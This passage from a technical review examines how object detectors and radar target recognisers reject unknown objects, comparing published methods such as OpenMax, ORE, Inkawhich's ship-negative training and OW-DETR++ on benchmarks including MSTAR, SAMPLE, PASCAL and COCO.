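UNKAD doubled the share of unknown objects found without reducing performance on known classes, but it still missed about 95% of the unknown objects. The last column may be too pessimistic because nobody has annotated every object in these photographs, and a correct detection of an unannotated object counts as an error. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore reject precision on unknown objects as a measure. Fontanel and colleagues themselves describe the performance as far from "ready to operate in the wild".

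They had expected the proposal network to find any kind of object. In their tests, it gave unknown objects an average objectness of 0.97, against 0.98 for known ones. But they averaged over foreground proposals, so the figure may be a poor guide to objects for which the network proposed no good box. Inkawhich and colleagues cite evidence that such networks overfit to known classes, and UNKAD's low recall fits that view better than the original expectation.

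Joseph and colleagues had already used a similar idea in their ORE system. It labels the regions with the highest objectness that don't overlap an annotated object as "unknown". A further loss pulls the feature vectors of each class towards a typical example and pushes them at least a set distance from those of other classes, including the unknown class. ORE then uses the energy score to decide whether an object is known.

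With the 20 PASCAL classes as known and the other 60 COCO classes as unknown, an ordinary Faster R-CNN gave a known label to 13,396 unknown objects. ORE reduced this to 8,234, close to the 7,080 from a detector trained with labels for all the unknown objects. Performance on known classes hardly changed.

However, the energy step fits one curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, using a validation set with labelled examples of both. Without that step, ORE gave a known label to 12,064 unknown objects, so about three-quarters of the improvement disappeared. A target recogniser could use this step only if somebody had already collected and labelled some unknown objects. The count also doesn't measure how many unknown objects ORE reported as unknown. Zhang and colleagues list a version of ORE, apparently without the energy step, that found only 4.9% of them.

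Unlike a reject class, ORE passes unknown objects to a person, who labels any of interest, and the detector then learns them as new classes. It keeps about 50 examples of each older class for further training so that it can still detect them. An operator who keeps seeing the same unknown vehicle could have it added to the target list this way, but only if the recogniser reports the vehicle.

Both methods need training scenes with a good variety of unlabelled objects. The MSTAR clutter scenes would provide some, because they contain isolated man-made objects. An ordinary reject class would train the recogniser to treat these objects like trees, while an unknown class would train it to report them. However, they are small buildings and vehicles from one part of Alabama, so the unknown class has the same coverage problem as the reject class. It is also harder to control, because the proposal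 network chooses its examples.

Two papers try to make detectors depend less on the known classes. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) leaves regions that look like unannotated objects out of the classification loss, so the detector doesn't learn to call them background. This method doesn't have to assume that the regions are all of one kind. *O1O* (2024) finds unlabelled objects from shape and depth, because methods that use colour images overfit to the appearance of the known classes. Shape might also help a radar recogniser, though a radar image has no direct equivalent of the depth map that *O1O* uses.

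### Several background classes

Another proposal is to replace the one background class with several. With a single reject class, a recogniser can't reject both hedges and barns if tanks lie between them in feature space. Two reject scores solve the problem. Suppose that the recogniser has only one feature, x, with hedges at −3, tanks at 0 and barns at 3, and that it uses these scores:

- hedge score: −x − 1.5
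- barn score: x − 1.5
- tank score: 0

The hedge score wins below −1.5 and the barn score wins above 1.5, which leaves the middle to tanks.

*Zero-Shot Object Detection* (2018), a paper on detecting classes from descriptions without example images, gives another reason for the change. A detector with one background class learns to put everything outside the known classes there, so it can easily put objects from new classes there too. The paper instead spreads background regions over many classes, alternating between assigning regions to classes and retraining the detector.

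Adding background classes doesn't always help. *DiGeo* (2023), a study of detectors that learn new classes from few examples, found that performance fell with more than one background class when training forced all classes as far apart as possible. The paper suggests that this treats the background as more diverse than it is and makes the model hard to train. It proposes keeping the background classes away from the object classes but letting the background classes stay close to one another.

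Song, Zhang and Lin (2022), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns*, apply several background classes to whole images. Their classifier has to learn five known classes from one or five images of each and reject images of other classes. It takes its negatives from the known images themselves:

1. Find the parts of the image that contribute most to its classification.
2. Reduce the weight of those parts and search again, to find parts of the object that the first search missed.
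3. Treat what remains after several searches as background.
4. Assign each background example to the nearest background class and train the classifier on it.

With five images per class from miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, this method achieved an AUROC of 78.2%, against 77.4% for the best earlier method. The gain was larger on birds, where the AUROC was 83.7%, against 75.1% for the researchers' own baseline. The AUROC varied considerably with the number of background classes, and on miniImageNet it was highest with two, while accuracy on known classes barely changed.

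The result is encouraging for coverage because background from pictures of known classes helped to reject whole objects of other classes. But unknown objects and patches of background fall into the same set of classes, so the operator still can't tell them apart. Someone would have to give the classes meanings, such as "vegetation" and "man-made object", and supply examples of each. *UC-OWOD* (2022) goes part of the way by sorting unknown objects into several unknown classes. It accepts a background region as a possible unknown object only if its objectness exceeds a threshold.

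### Finding objects first and identifying them second

The last design makes the two decisions in separate networks. In the system that Inkawhich and colleagues built, a proposal network picks out 100 regions of each image and gives each an objectness score, without classifying it. The system then passes each cropped region to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with a small classifier on top. If the energy score is too low, the system labels the object "unknown", and otherwise the classifier names it. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) describes a related scheme in a single detector. Its classifier chooses between the known classes and "other", and an objectness score then splits "other" into unknown objects and background.

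Inkawhich and colleagues treat the output as a three-way choice between known object, unknown object and background, so they measure each separation on its own. The table gives AUROC for the version with the medium-sized DINOv2 network. For the photographs, they trained on PASCAL and tested on COCO. For the ships, they used overhead images of coasts and counted ships in the "other" categories as unknown objects.

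| Test | Known against unknown objects | Unknown objects against background |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Ships from overhead | 77.2% | 94.2% |

On photographs, the system was good at telling whether an object was known and poor at telling an unknown object from background. On ships, the harder task was telling unknown ships from known ones, probably because an unknown ship looks much like a known ship and little like water or a quay. An armoured vehicle of an unknown type in an open field is closer to the ship case. A recogniser would probably notice it but might well label it a T-72.

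Both columns cover only regions that the proposal network picked out. The researchers note that "even a detector with a perfect classifier is useless" if it never receives the right regions. When they replaced the proposal network with the one from Faster R-CNN, average recall, a measure of how many objects of any kind the system finds, fell from 43.2% to 37.2%. Replacing the energy test with a softmax threshold left recall unchanged and reduced the AUROC for known against unknown objects only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

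They also propose a single measure for the whole trade-off. They set the energy limit so that the system finds 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the unknown objects, and average its precision on known classes at those 21 points. Precision counts as zero at any level the system can't reach. The system scored 25.0% on photographs, against 18.8% for the best competing method, and 55.4% on ships, against 46.9%. Its precision on known classes alone was slightly lower than that of the best competitors.

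These recall figures are based on up to 100 boxes per image, far more than an operator could check. The system ranks its boxes by objectness multiplied by the largest softmax probability, and this ranking would determine which boxes made a shorter list. With ten target types, an unknown object with an objectness of 90% and an even spread over types would score only 9%. A T-72 with an objectness of 60% and a softmax probability of 90% would score 54%. A short list would therefore tend to leave out the objects least like any known type, so a target recogniser would do better to rank unknown objects by objectness alone.

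According to *Beyond Proposals* (2026), detectors that judge each box independently can also switch between "known" and "unknown" when the box moves slightly. An operator might then see both labels on one vehicle.

The classifier in this design needs no training negatives, though its user still needs a validation set to choose the energy limit. The proposal network needs annotated objects, and a setting controls how strongly it favours the known classes. The design therefore moves most of the coverage problem to the proposal network, which must recognise a broad enough range of things as objects. DINOv2 helps with photographs because it was trained on a very large and varied collection of images, but its features may not separate unfamiliar objects in radar images.

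Radar engineers have long divided the work in a similar way, with the same weakness. In the Lincoln Laboratory system of 1997, the classifier could call a new vehicle "unknown" only if the prescreener and the discriminator had passed it on. Those earlier stages could discard a vehicle with an unusual size or pattern of bright points.

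## Tests on radar images and radar signals

Most of the evidence so far on whether training with some non-targets helps a recogniser reject others comes from photographs and handwritten characters. Radar researchers have run far fewer such tests. Many trained their recognisers on targets alone, which shows how well a recogniser can do without non-target examples. Others used ships, simulated vehicles or whatever lay in the background of the training images as non-targets.

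### Training on targets alone

When Srinivas tested rejection on MSTAR, the training images included no clutter and no confuser vehicles, as in the earlier MSTAR studies that this work follows. For each of the ten target types, Srinivas fitted two probability models to features that separate an image's broad shapes from its fine detail. One model describes that type and the other describes the remaining nine. The score of a chip x for type k is

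score = log [fₖ(x) / gₖ(x)]

where fₖ(x) says how common chips like x are among type k, and gₖ(x) says how common they are among the other types. The recogniser rejects a chip if all ten scores fall below a threshold.

Srinivas reports that this method beat four older ones against both confusers and clutter, but presents the results as curves and quotes no false alarm rates. The method also shares a weakness with the softmax that training on targets alone does not prevent. Its score depends on the ratio of two values, so it ignores their overall level. A T-72 chip might have values of 10⁻²⁰ under the T-72 model and 10⁻²⁴ under the model for the other types, which gives it a score of 4, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A boulder unlike any vehicle might have values of 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻⁶⁶, which gives it a score of 6, so any threshold that accepts the tank also accepts the boulder.

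Radar researchers have also adopted OpenMax, which moves part of a type's score to an "unknown" class when an image lies unusually far from that type's average. In *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images* (2022), Giusti, Ghio and colleagues tested it on SAMPLE, which pairs measured radar images of military vehicles with simulated ones. They trained a small network on 630 images of eight vehicles, then tested it on 434 other images of those eight and 104 images of two unseen vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer and the BMP-2.

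Their worked examples show why distance can help. One chip scored highest for the M2, an American infantry carrier (20.95), and the BTR-70 (16.17). A softmax would classify it as an M2 with 99% confidence. But the chip lay about 20 units from the average scores of both types, whereas a chip the network correctly classified as a BTR-70 lay only 5.5 units from that type's average. OpenMax gave the first chip an unknown score of 39.9 and rejected it.

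OpenMax has trouble when the known vehicles resemble one another. In the same study, the average M548, a tracked cargo carrier, scored 29.3 for its own type and 18.1 for the M35 truck. Because an M548 is far from the average M35, OpenMax moves most of the 18.1 to the unknown class. With the usual discount for lower-ranked types, this M548's unknown score comes to about 16, well below 29.3, so OpenMax accepts it. But in a network that rarely produces negative scores, such contributions can add up until OpenMax rejects known vehicles. Large negative scores can lower the unknown score so much that OpenMax accepts unknown vehicles.

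The usual remedy is to adjust only the highest few scores, but Giusti and colleagues object that choosing how many requires prior knowledge. Their version accounts for how similar the known types are to one another, and they report that it does better on both known and unknown vehicles. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, pursued the same aim on MSTAR. The evidence from SAMPLE is limited. With 52 images of each unseen vehicle, a measured rejection rate of 80% could easily be ten points off by chance, and two vehicles provide little evidence about the thousands of others that a radar might meet.

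### Aircraft under jamming

Some radars record how strong the echo is at each distance along the line of sight, which gives a one-dimensional signal called a range profile instead of an image. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify aircraft from simulated range profiles with added noise and one to four kinds of jamming. For the rejection test, they treated nine aircraft as known types and three as unknown, and applied OpenMax to the network's features.

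The recogniser accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft and reached an AUROC of 90.5%, but the paper doesn't report how many unknown aircraft it accepted at that setting. If the scores of known and unknown aircraft followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 90.5% would put their averages about 1.85 standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepts 99.75% of known aircraft would lie about 2.8 standard deviations below their average, and so about 0.95 below the average for unknown aircraft. The recogniser would then accept about 83% of the unknown aircraft. The real scores may not be normal, but the example shows that a recogniser can have a high AUROC and accept nearly all targets while rejecting few unknown objects.

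The training and test profiles had the same mixture of jamming, so only the aircraft types were new. Every profile contained a real aircraft, so the experiment did not test whether the recogniser could reject the false echoes that jamming can create, as it would need to in use.

### Other target types as negatives

A recogniser trained only on targets still has negative examples of a kind, because every T-72 is a non-target for the BMP-2 output. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) used this idea on images from visible and thermal cameras in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*. They used no radar data, but their vehicles were much the same as those in the radar tests.

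They gave each known type its own yes/no classifier alongside the ordinary softmax classifier. The loss for a chip x of type y is

L = −log p_y(x) − log(1 − pⱼ(x))

where p is the output of a yes/no classifier and j is the wrong type with the highest output. Suppose a T-72 gets 0.9 from the T-72 classifier, 0.6 from the BMP-2 classifier and 0.1 from the pickup classifier. The loss is 0.11 + 0.92, and training lowers the BMP-2 output while leaving the pickup output alone. Each classifier therefore learns mainly from its nearest negatives. At run time, the softmax classifier proposes a type, and the recogniser accepts the chip only if that type's yes/no classifier gives at least 0.9.

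The data covered eight vehicles (a pickup, a sport vehicle and six military types) at distances of one to three kilometres. In each of three random splits, five vehicles were known and three were unknown. The table gives AUROC.

| Images | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | Yes/no classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, 1 km | 96.1% | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Visible, 3 km | 89.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Visible, all distances | 94.7% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
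| Thermal, 1 km | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Thermal, 3 km | 86.1% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Thermal, all distances | 92.0% | 90.8% | 92.9% |

On the pooled images, Safaei and colleagues' method beat the softmax threshold by 0.2 points on visible images and 0.9 on thermal ones. They call this lead considerable, but it is smaller than the standard deviations of their own results, which were 1.4 and 2.3 points. Their lead was larger when they counted "unknown" as a sixth label and measured accuracy, at 86.3% against 81.1% on visible images. This accuracy depends on each method's threshold, and the paper gives a threshold only for its own method.

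The choice of negatives mattered within this method. Training the yes/no classifiers on all the other types in the ordinary way gave an AUROC of 90.7% on visible images, lower than that of the plain softmax threshold. Concentrating on the hardest wrong type accounts for most of the rise to 94.9%. Near negatives therefore helped more than a larger number of mixed ones, but using them only brought the method level with a much simpler one.

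The random splits mix easy and hard cases, and a single average covers both. A pickup among armoured vehicles is probably easier to reject than a BMP-2. At three kilometres, the standard deviations were seven to nine points, which suggests that the result depended heavily on which vehicles were treated as unknown. The researchers also cropped each image to the vehicle, so the test included no clutter.

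### Aircraft that the detector had learned to ignore

Xiao, Li and Wang (2024), in *OSAD*, tested object detectors on unknown aircraft in images from Gaofen-3, a Chinese radar satellite. Their training set had 830 aircraft of five types, and their test sets included up to three additional types.

Xiao and colleagues' detector, OSAD, extends Faster R-CNN. It keeps an average feature vector for each known type and labels a detection "unknown" if it lies too far from all of them. The paper describes the measure as cosine distance, which can't exceed 2, but gives the limit as 13, so part of the description must be wrong. Xiao and colleagues compared OSAD with several other methods, including PROSER, which adds an extra output to the classifier as a placeholder for unknown types. PROSER had no labelled examples of other aircraft to train this output on.

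The table shows two tests, each with three unknown aircraft types. In one, according to the researchers, aircraft of the unknown types had appeared in the training images without annotations, so the detector had trained on them as background. In the other, the unknown types were entirely new. Average precision (AP) is higher when a detector finds many of the unknown aircraft with few false reports.

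| Detector | Unlabelled in training: unknowns given a known label | Unlabelled in training: AP on unknowns | Entirely new: unknowns given a known label | Entirely new: AP on unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 96 | 0% | 108 | 0% |
| PROSER (extra output) | 105 | 9.5% | 110 | 17.3% |
| OSAD (distance) | 59 | 12.0% | 64 | 18.4% |

All three detectors have a background class, but Faster R-CNN still labelled about 100 unknown aircraft as known types, as one would expect of near negatives.

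The extra output and the distance rule were about equally good at finding unknown aircraft, but the distance rule gave far fewer of them a known label. PROSER gave slightly more of them a known label than the plain detector did. OSAD also has a component that adds context from the wider image and another that finds boxes by position and shape, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance rule. In a separate test with two unknown types, these two components cut the number of unknown aircraft given a known label from 55 to 41, and adding the distance rule cut it to 32, so the rule accounted for 9 of the 23 errors avoided.

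This is the closest any of these radar studies comes to the comparison a designer would most like to see, in which a reject class trained on real negatives is tested against a distance rule on the same unseen non-targets.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the detectors were better at finding new aircraft types than types that had appeared unlabelled in training. OSAD's AP was 18.4% on the new types and 12.0% on the unlabelled ones. They suspect that the detector had learned to treat the unlabelled aircraft as background. If they are right, it rejected new images of those aircraft as background, and did so less often for other unfamiliar types, as the coverage argument predicts. But the two tests used different images and a different mixture of known and unknown aircraft, which could also explain part of the gap.

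### Ships as negatives

The most informative radar experiment on the central question is in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023). Inkawhich, a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, collected about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips from eight public sources. About 90% of the chips showed ships. One source contained civilian vehicles, and none contained the MSTAR vehicles.

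Inkawhich first used these chips to train a network to extract features. The training method makes two altered copies of each chip and pulls their feature vectors together while pushing those of different chips apart. Inkawhich then froze the network and trained a small classifier on top of it, using only a few images of each MSTAR target. One version also used the same 100,000 chips as negatives through outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give every target type equal probability on these chips. Both versions reject a chip when its largest softmax probability is too low.

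In each run, seven of the ten MSTAR types were targets and the other three were unseen vehicles. The other test sets were simulated vehicles on three kinds of ground, random noise, and handwritten digits. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 250 runs, for 5 and 25 training images per target.

| Unseen negatives | 5 images, no negatives | 5 images, ships as negatives | 25 images, no negatives | 25 images, ships as negatives |
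|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 64.1% | 67.2% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles, roads | 56.3% | 95.9% | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" ground | 50.8% | 90.5% | 61.2% | 93.6% |
| Simulated vehicles, grass | 40.3% | 87.0% | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Random noise | 27.0% | 99.5% | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 15.5% | 95.8% | 22.2% | 95.8% |

When trained without negatives, the recogniser did worse than chance at telling real targets from noise and digits. At 25 images per target, a chip of random noise outscored a real target in almost four comparisons out of five, so no threshold on the softmax score could have usefully separated the two. Training on negatives that were mostly ships nearly eliminated the problem, although ships look nothing like noise or digits. This is strong evidence that a recogniser can learn to reject kinds of negative it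 was not shown.

On the held-out vehicles, the same 100,000 negatives raised AUROC by only 2.3 points at 25 images per target. The largest gain was 6.0 points, from 70.2% to 76.2%, at 10 images per target. Extra images of the targets helped far more. Going from 5 to 25 images per type raised AUROC on the held-out vehicles by about 17 points, with or without negatives, though it did little for the recogniser with negatives on the other test sets. That makes sense, because telling a BTR-60 from a BTR-70 takes detailed knowledge of the BTR-70, and adding more images of ships doesn't provide it.

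Under the same assumption of normal scores with equal spread, a recogniser with an AUROC of 84% would still accept about 59% of the unseen vehicles at a threshold that kept 95% of the targets. The recogniser trained without negatives would accept 64%.

Simulated images differ from measured ones in ways unrelated to the vehicle, and the large gains on simulated vehicles may come partly from the recogniser rejecting images because of those differences. The gains therefore don't show that ships would help it reject a real lorry.

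Inkawhich also found a problem that negatives did not solve. The training images were taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees. At 30 degrees, the scores for known targets fell to about the same level as those for the held-out vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject most unseen vehicles would therefore also reject most targets seen from the steeper angle. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on known targets only slightly, from 90.6% to 89.3% with ten types and 25 images of each.

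### Confuser vehicles as negatives

Training on other vehicles might help a recogniser reject unfamiliar vehicles more than training on ships does. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained recognisers on ten target types and three confuser types, and kept further confuser types for testing. They used an enlarged version of SAMPLE that includes MSTAR vehicles.

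The researchers trained mostly on simulated images, made by a program that follows radar waves as they bounce around a 3D model of a vehicle and computes the image a radar would form. They added between 0 and 250 measured images. They trained the networks with the Objectosphere loss, which gives targets long feature vectors and non-targets short ones. The recogniser rejects a chip if its vector is too short. They also averaged the outputs of 25 networks trained from different random starting weights.

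| Training images | Networks averaged | AUROC | Targets named correctly, no confusers in test | Accuracy on all images, counting rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 82.3% | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| Simulated only | 25 | 79.7% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| Simulated and 250 measured | 1 | 91.2% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| Simulated and 250 measured | 25 | 95.2% | 92.2% | 74.0% |

Adding measured images to the training data made the biggest difference. A few hundred raised AUROC by nine points for a single network and doubled the share of targets identified correctly. Averaging networks helped only when the training data included measured images. Without them, Flynn and colleagues' figures show that averaging lowered AUROC from 82.3% to 79.7%, although they write that it improved AUROC for every amount of measured data.

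Flynn's 250 measured images, spread over 13 vehicle types, come to about 19 per type, close to the 20 per type in Inkawhich's test with ships as negatives. Inkawhich's recogniser reached 81.9% on held-out vehicles, and a single one of Flynn's networks reached 91.2%. The nine-point difference might be due to using vehicles as negatives, but it might equally be due to Flynn's simulated images, which showed every target from many sides, or to the different choice of unseen vehicles.

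Flynn and colleagues didn't train any network without the three confusers, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 91.2% came from training on the confusers and how much from training on the targets. Their test set consists of all the measured images that they didn't use for training. By that definition, it includes new images of the three confuser types used in training, so the AUROC may combine results for familiar confusers with results for unseen ones. Separate figures for the two would have measured how far training on some confusers carries over to others.

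The last column of the table is a useful check on the AUROC figures. With 25 networks and 250 measured images, the recogniser named 92% of targets correctly when the test had no confusers. When it also had to reject confusers, its accuracy over all images was 74%. The researchers attribute much of the loss to confusers that it labelled as one of two target types. Accuracy fell this much even though the AUROC was 95% and they chose the threshold from the ROC curve to give the best balance of errors.

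### Making up negatives

A designer with a 3D model of a tractor can simulate radar chips of it from every side, without finding a tractor or flying a radar. The results above suggest that simulated images are a poor substitute for measured ones when they are the only training data, but they may still be worth adding as negatives. Simulation makes the list of negatives easier to extend, but the designer still needs a list, because they have to think of the tractor before they can simulate it.

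A generative network can produce negatives without anyone choosing the objects. G-OpenMax does this by creating artificial unknowns and training an extra class on them. These studies report results for it only on photographs. With six CIFAR-10 categories as known classes and four as unknown, Safaei and colleagues report an AUROC of 67.5% for G-OpenMax, 67.7% for a softmax threshold and 69.5% for ordinary OpenMax, so the artificial negatives did not help. They consider such methods unsuitable for anything more complicated than handwritten characters because realistic images are hard to generate. That objection is probably weaker now, since image generators have improved a great deal since 2022. However, a generator that learns only from known targets still has no information about how a combine harvester appears on radar.

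### Fourteen vehicles

The radar tests on ground vehicles use very few individual vehicles. MSTAR has thousands of images, but those of the ten standard types show only 14 vehicles: three T-72s, three BMP-2s and one of each of the other eight types. In the standard benchmark, vehicles with the same serial numbers appear in both training and testing. The T-62 in the test images, for example, is the same tank the network trained on, viewed from an angle two degrees shallower.

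SAMPLE adds less independent evidence than it appears to, because it shares vehicles with MSTAR. Of the ten vehicles that Giusti and colleagues used, five have the same serial numbers as MSTAR vehicles: a BTR-70, a T-72, a ZSU-23/4, the 2S1 howitzer and the BMP-2. The 2S1 and the BMP-2 were their only unknowns. Two studies that reject "unseen" howitzers, one using MSTAR and the other SAMPLE, may therefore be rejecting the same howitzer.

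This probably makes rejection look easier than it is. If the recogniser was trained on only one BTR-70, it can learn that vehicle's dents, hatches and stowed equipment as though they were features of the type. Its feature vectors for the BTR-70 will then form a tight cluster, and a distance rule can use a tight limit without rejecting any BTR-70 in the test. In the field, other BTR-70s will have different equipment and damage, so their feature vectors will be more spread out. The designer will have to loosen the limit to accept them, which will also let in unfamiliar vehicles.

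Srinivas measured how much this matters for naming vehicles. On the standard test, the best method named 95% of vehicles correctly. On a four-type problem with several variants of the T-72, it averaged 85%, with 79% on one variant absent from training. On four vehicles at a depression angle of 30 degrees, the average was 80%. The separate experiments on confusers and clutter used the standard test images as targets, so they measured how well the recogniser rejects non-targets only when the targets are familiar from training.

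Classifiers' reliance on the ground behind MSTAR vehicles can also distort rejection tests. If each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, a recogniser could reject a held-out vehicle because the ground was unfamiliar, yet score as if it had recognised a new kind of vehicle. Inkawhich's results show that the ground can matter. Across three sets of simulated vehicles, which appear from their description to differ mainly in background, AUROC ranged from 87% on grass to 97% on roads when the recogniser had trained with negatives, and from 53% to 68% when it had not.

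MSTAR's vehicles and clutter were recorded in different modes, which may make the clutter easier to reject even for recognisers trained only on targets. These recognisers can't learn to tell the modes apart, because their training data contains no clutter, but the difference may still make clutter look unlike the targets they were trained on.

Researchers could run a much harder test with the existing MSTAR images. They would mask the ground in every chip, and the recogniser would have to accept T-72 variants at depression angles, both absent from training, while rejecting vehicle types it had never seen. Inkawhich's comparison of targets at 30 degrees with held-out vehicles comes closest among these studies, and the recogniser could hardly tell the two groups apart.

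## Tests on aerial images and general object detectors

The radar tests on ground vehicles use very few objects. Detectors of everyday objects provide a much larger test of the reject class, because many of them train a background class on almost everything outside the labelled boxes in thousands of photographs. If enough negatives could teach a network to reject unfamiliar things, these detectors should be able to reject them.

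### How detectors use the background class

In 2020, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, proposed the first protocol for testing detectors on objects outside their training classes. Three of the four researchers had also written the 2018 critique of the reject class. They group current detectors by how they turn a region down:

- Faster R-CNN and SSD have a background output next to the outputs for the known classes, with one softmax over all of them.
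- RetinaNet gives each known class its own yes/no output and has no background output. It rejects a region by giving every class a low probability.
- The YOLO detectors compute an objectness score for the region as well as a score for each class.

Detectors use their background class differently from the way a classifier uses a reject class. Suppose a region that shows a T-72 gets 55% for background, 40% for T-72 and 5% for BMP-2. A classifier would reject the region, but a detector reports a T-72 with 40% confidence, and the user decides where to set the threshold. According to Dhamija and colleagues, the usual evaluation of detectors ignores which output is highest because background often beats the correct class even on known objects. The background output affects the result only by taking probability away from the other classes. The 40% is the best-type score that Bitterwolf and colleagues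 recommend, so detectors at least use the safer of the two scores that a reject class offers.

The researchers trained detectors on the 20 PASCAL classes and tested them on pictures of other things, including elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches. In the paper's opening example, Faster R-CNN wrongly reported a cow with 96% confidence and a horse with 93%, and RetinaNet wrongly reported a cow with 77%. They conclude that detectors often give unknown objects a known label with very high confidence, again because it is impossible to sample every kind of negative. Neither the background class nor the yes/no outputs limit open space risk.

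YOLO's designers meant its objectness score to be the probability that a region contains one of the known objects, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it is also high for many unknown objects. They suggest reading it as "generic objectness". The score is therefore a poor filter for confusers, but it might help detect vehicles that aren't on the target list.

Standard scores on PASCAL and COCO hide all this because they count a false alarm on an unknown object and one on a patch of texture as the same error. The 2020 study therefore introduced a measure called wilderness impact:

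wilderness impact = P_K / P_K∪U − 1

Here P_K is the detector's precision (the share of its reported boxes that are correct) on a test without unknown objects, and P_K∪U is its precision once the test includes them. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 boxes, of which 800 are correct. When images of unknown objects are added, it reports 100 more boxes, all wrongly given known labels. Precision falls from 80% to 72.7%, and the wilderness impact is 0.10. This figure depends on how many unknown objects the tester adds. Twice as many such images would give about 0.20 for the same detector, so two published figures are comparable only if the tests used the same mixture of known and unknown objects.

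### Objects that the training photographs already contained

A photograph labelled for 20 classes contains many other things. Dhamija and colleagues distinguish things a detector learns to ignore in training, such as grass, trees and sky, from objects that don't appear until the test. They add a third category, the mixed unknown, for detection datasets in which the two can't be told apart. If a tester counts every object outside the 20 classes as unknown, some of those objects may have appeared unlabelled in the training photographs, in which case the detector has already had practice ignoring them.

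The problem affects the most common benchmark. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, report that many PASCAL training photographs contain unlabelled objects from the 60 COCO classes that researchers then use as unknowns.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, explain why the distinction matters. If a detector reports an object that appeared as background in its training images, training failed to teach it to ignore that object. If the object never appeared in training, the detector had no chance to learn to ignore it. More training might fix the first error but not necessarily the second, and a benchmark that mixes them can't show which one a method has reduced.

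Their remedy is to take a fully labelled dataset, choose some classes to treat as unknown, and delete every training image that contains an object from one of them. If only the labels were removed, the detector would learn to treat those objects as background. The test images keep all their labels, so the tester can count how often the detector assigns an unknown object to a known class. This gave 15 known and five unknown classes on PASCAL, and 50 known and 30 unknown on COCO. The deletions can also remove many images of known classes. If "person" is unknown and "handbag" is known, for example, most of the handbag images are deleted too.

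To test how a recogniser treats unseen tractors, a radar engineer would also have to remove every training scene that contains a tractor. Xiao and colleagues applied this distinction to aircraft in radar images, testing once with unlabelled aircraft in the training set and once without, and got different results.

Miller and colleagues used their benchmark to test GMM-Det, a form of distance-based rejection. Ordinary training only requires the correct class to score higher than the rest. GMM-Det adds a loss term that pulls each object's scores towards a fixed point for its class. With two classes, tank and truck, the point for tanks might be (5, −5). An unfamiliar object that scores 1 for tank and −3 for truck gets a softmax probability of 98% for tank, but it lies 4.5 units from the tank point. GMM-Det then fits several bell-shaped clusters to each class and rejects an object that is improbable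 under all of them.

GMM-Det needs no sample of unknown objects. To choose the number of clusters, the researchers used known objects that the detector had misclassified in place of unknown ones. They report that GMM-Det rejected unknown objects more reliably than earlier uncertainty methods on three datasets, with only one pass through the network. The earlier methods run the network many times with random changes, which can slow a detector from 30 frames a second to five. The third dataset, pictures of a person holding objects up to a robot, was too small to train on, so the detector was trained on all of COCO. COCO has no label for wallets or hairclips, two of the unknown objects, but its photographs may well contain some, so this test probably has mixed unknowns too.

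Ammar and colleagues compared detectors on both kinds of test. For the test with unlabelled unknowns, they trained on PASCAL and tested on PASCAL and COCO together. For the other, they built OpenImagesRoad from 228,153 road photographs, with 50 known classes and 113 unknown ones, and excluded every picture containing an unknown object from training. The table covers the full test sets.

| Detector | Unlabelled in training: unknowns found | Unlabelled in training: unknowns given a known label | Never in training: unknowns found | Never in training: AP on unknowns |
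|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 14.5% | 3,712 | 71.5% | 9.3% |
| RandBox | 20.5% | 44,224 | 49.0% | 3.1% |
| OW-DETR | 13.4% | 41,643 | 31.6% | 0.2% |
| OW-DETR++ | 36.0% | 13,470 | 74.5% | 3.1% |

OpenDet packs the features of each known class closely together and treats the sparse regions of feature space between them as unknown. The other three train an "unknown" output on unlabelled regions of the training photographs, and OW-DETR++, Ammar and colleagues' own version, uses DINOv2 to help pick those regions. On PASCAL and COCO, OW-DETR++ found two and a half times as many unknown objects as OpenDet. On the road scenes, where the training images contained no unknown objects, that lead almost disappeared, and OpenDet's average precision on unknowns was three times as high. Ammar and colleagues expect detectors that learn from unlabelled regions to do relatively better when the unknown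 objects appear in the training images. The coverage argument therefore also applies to a trained "unknown" class, which depends on the examples it gets.

The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. OW-DETR++ was still better than OpenDet at finding boxes on road scenes. When the researchers used pictures that contained only unknown objects and accepted any label from the right general group, such as "aeroplane" for a helicopter, its average precision was 37.9%, against 11.7% for OpenDet. OpenDet often reported the same object twice, once as known and once as unknown.

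### A plain detector as the baseline

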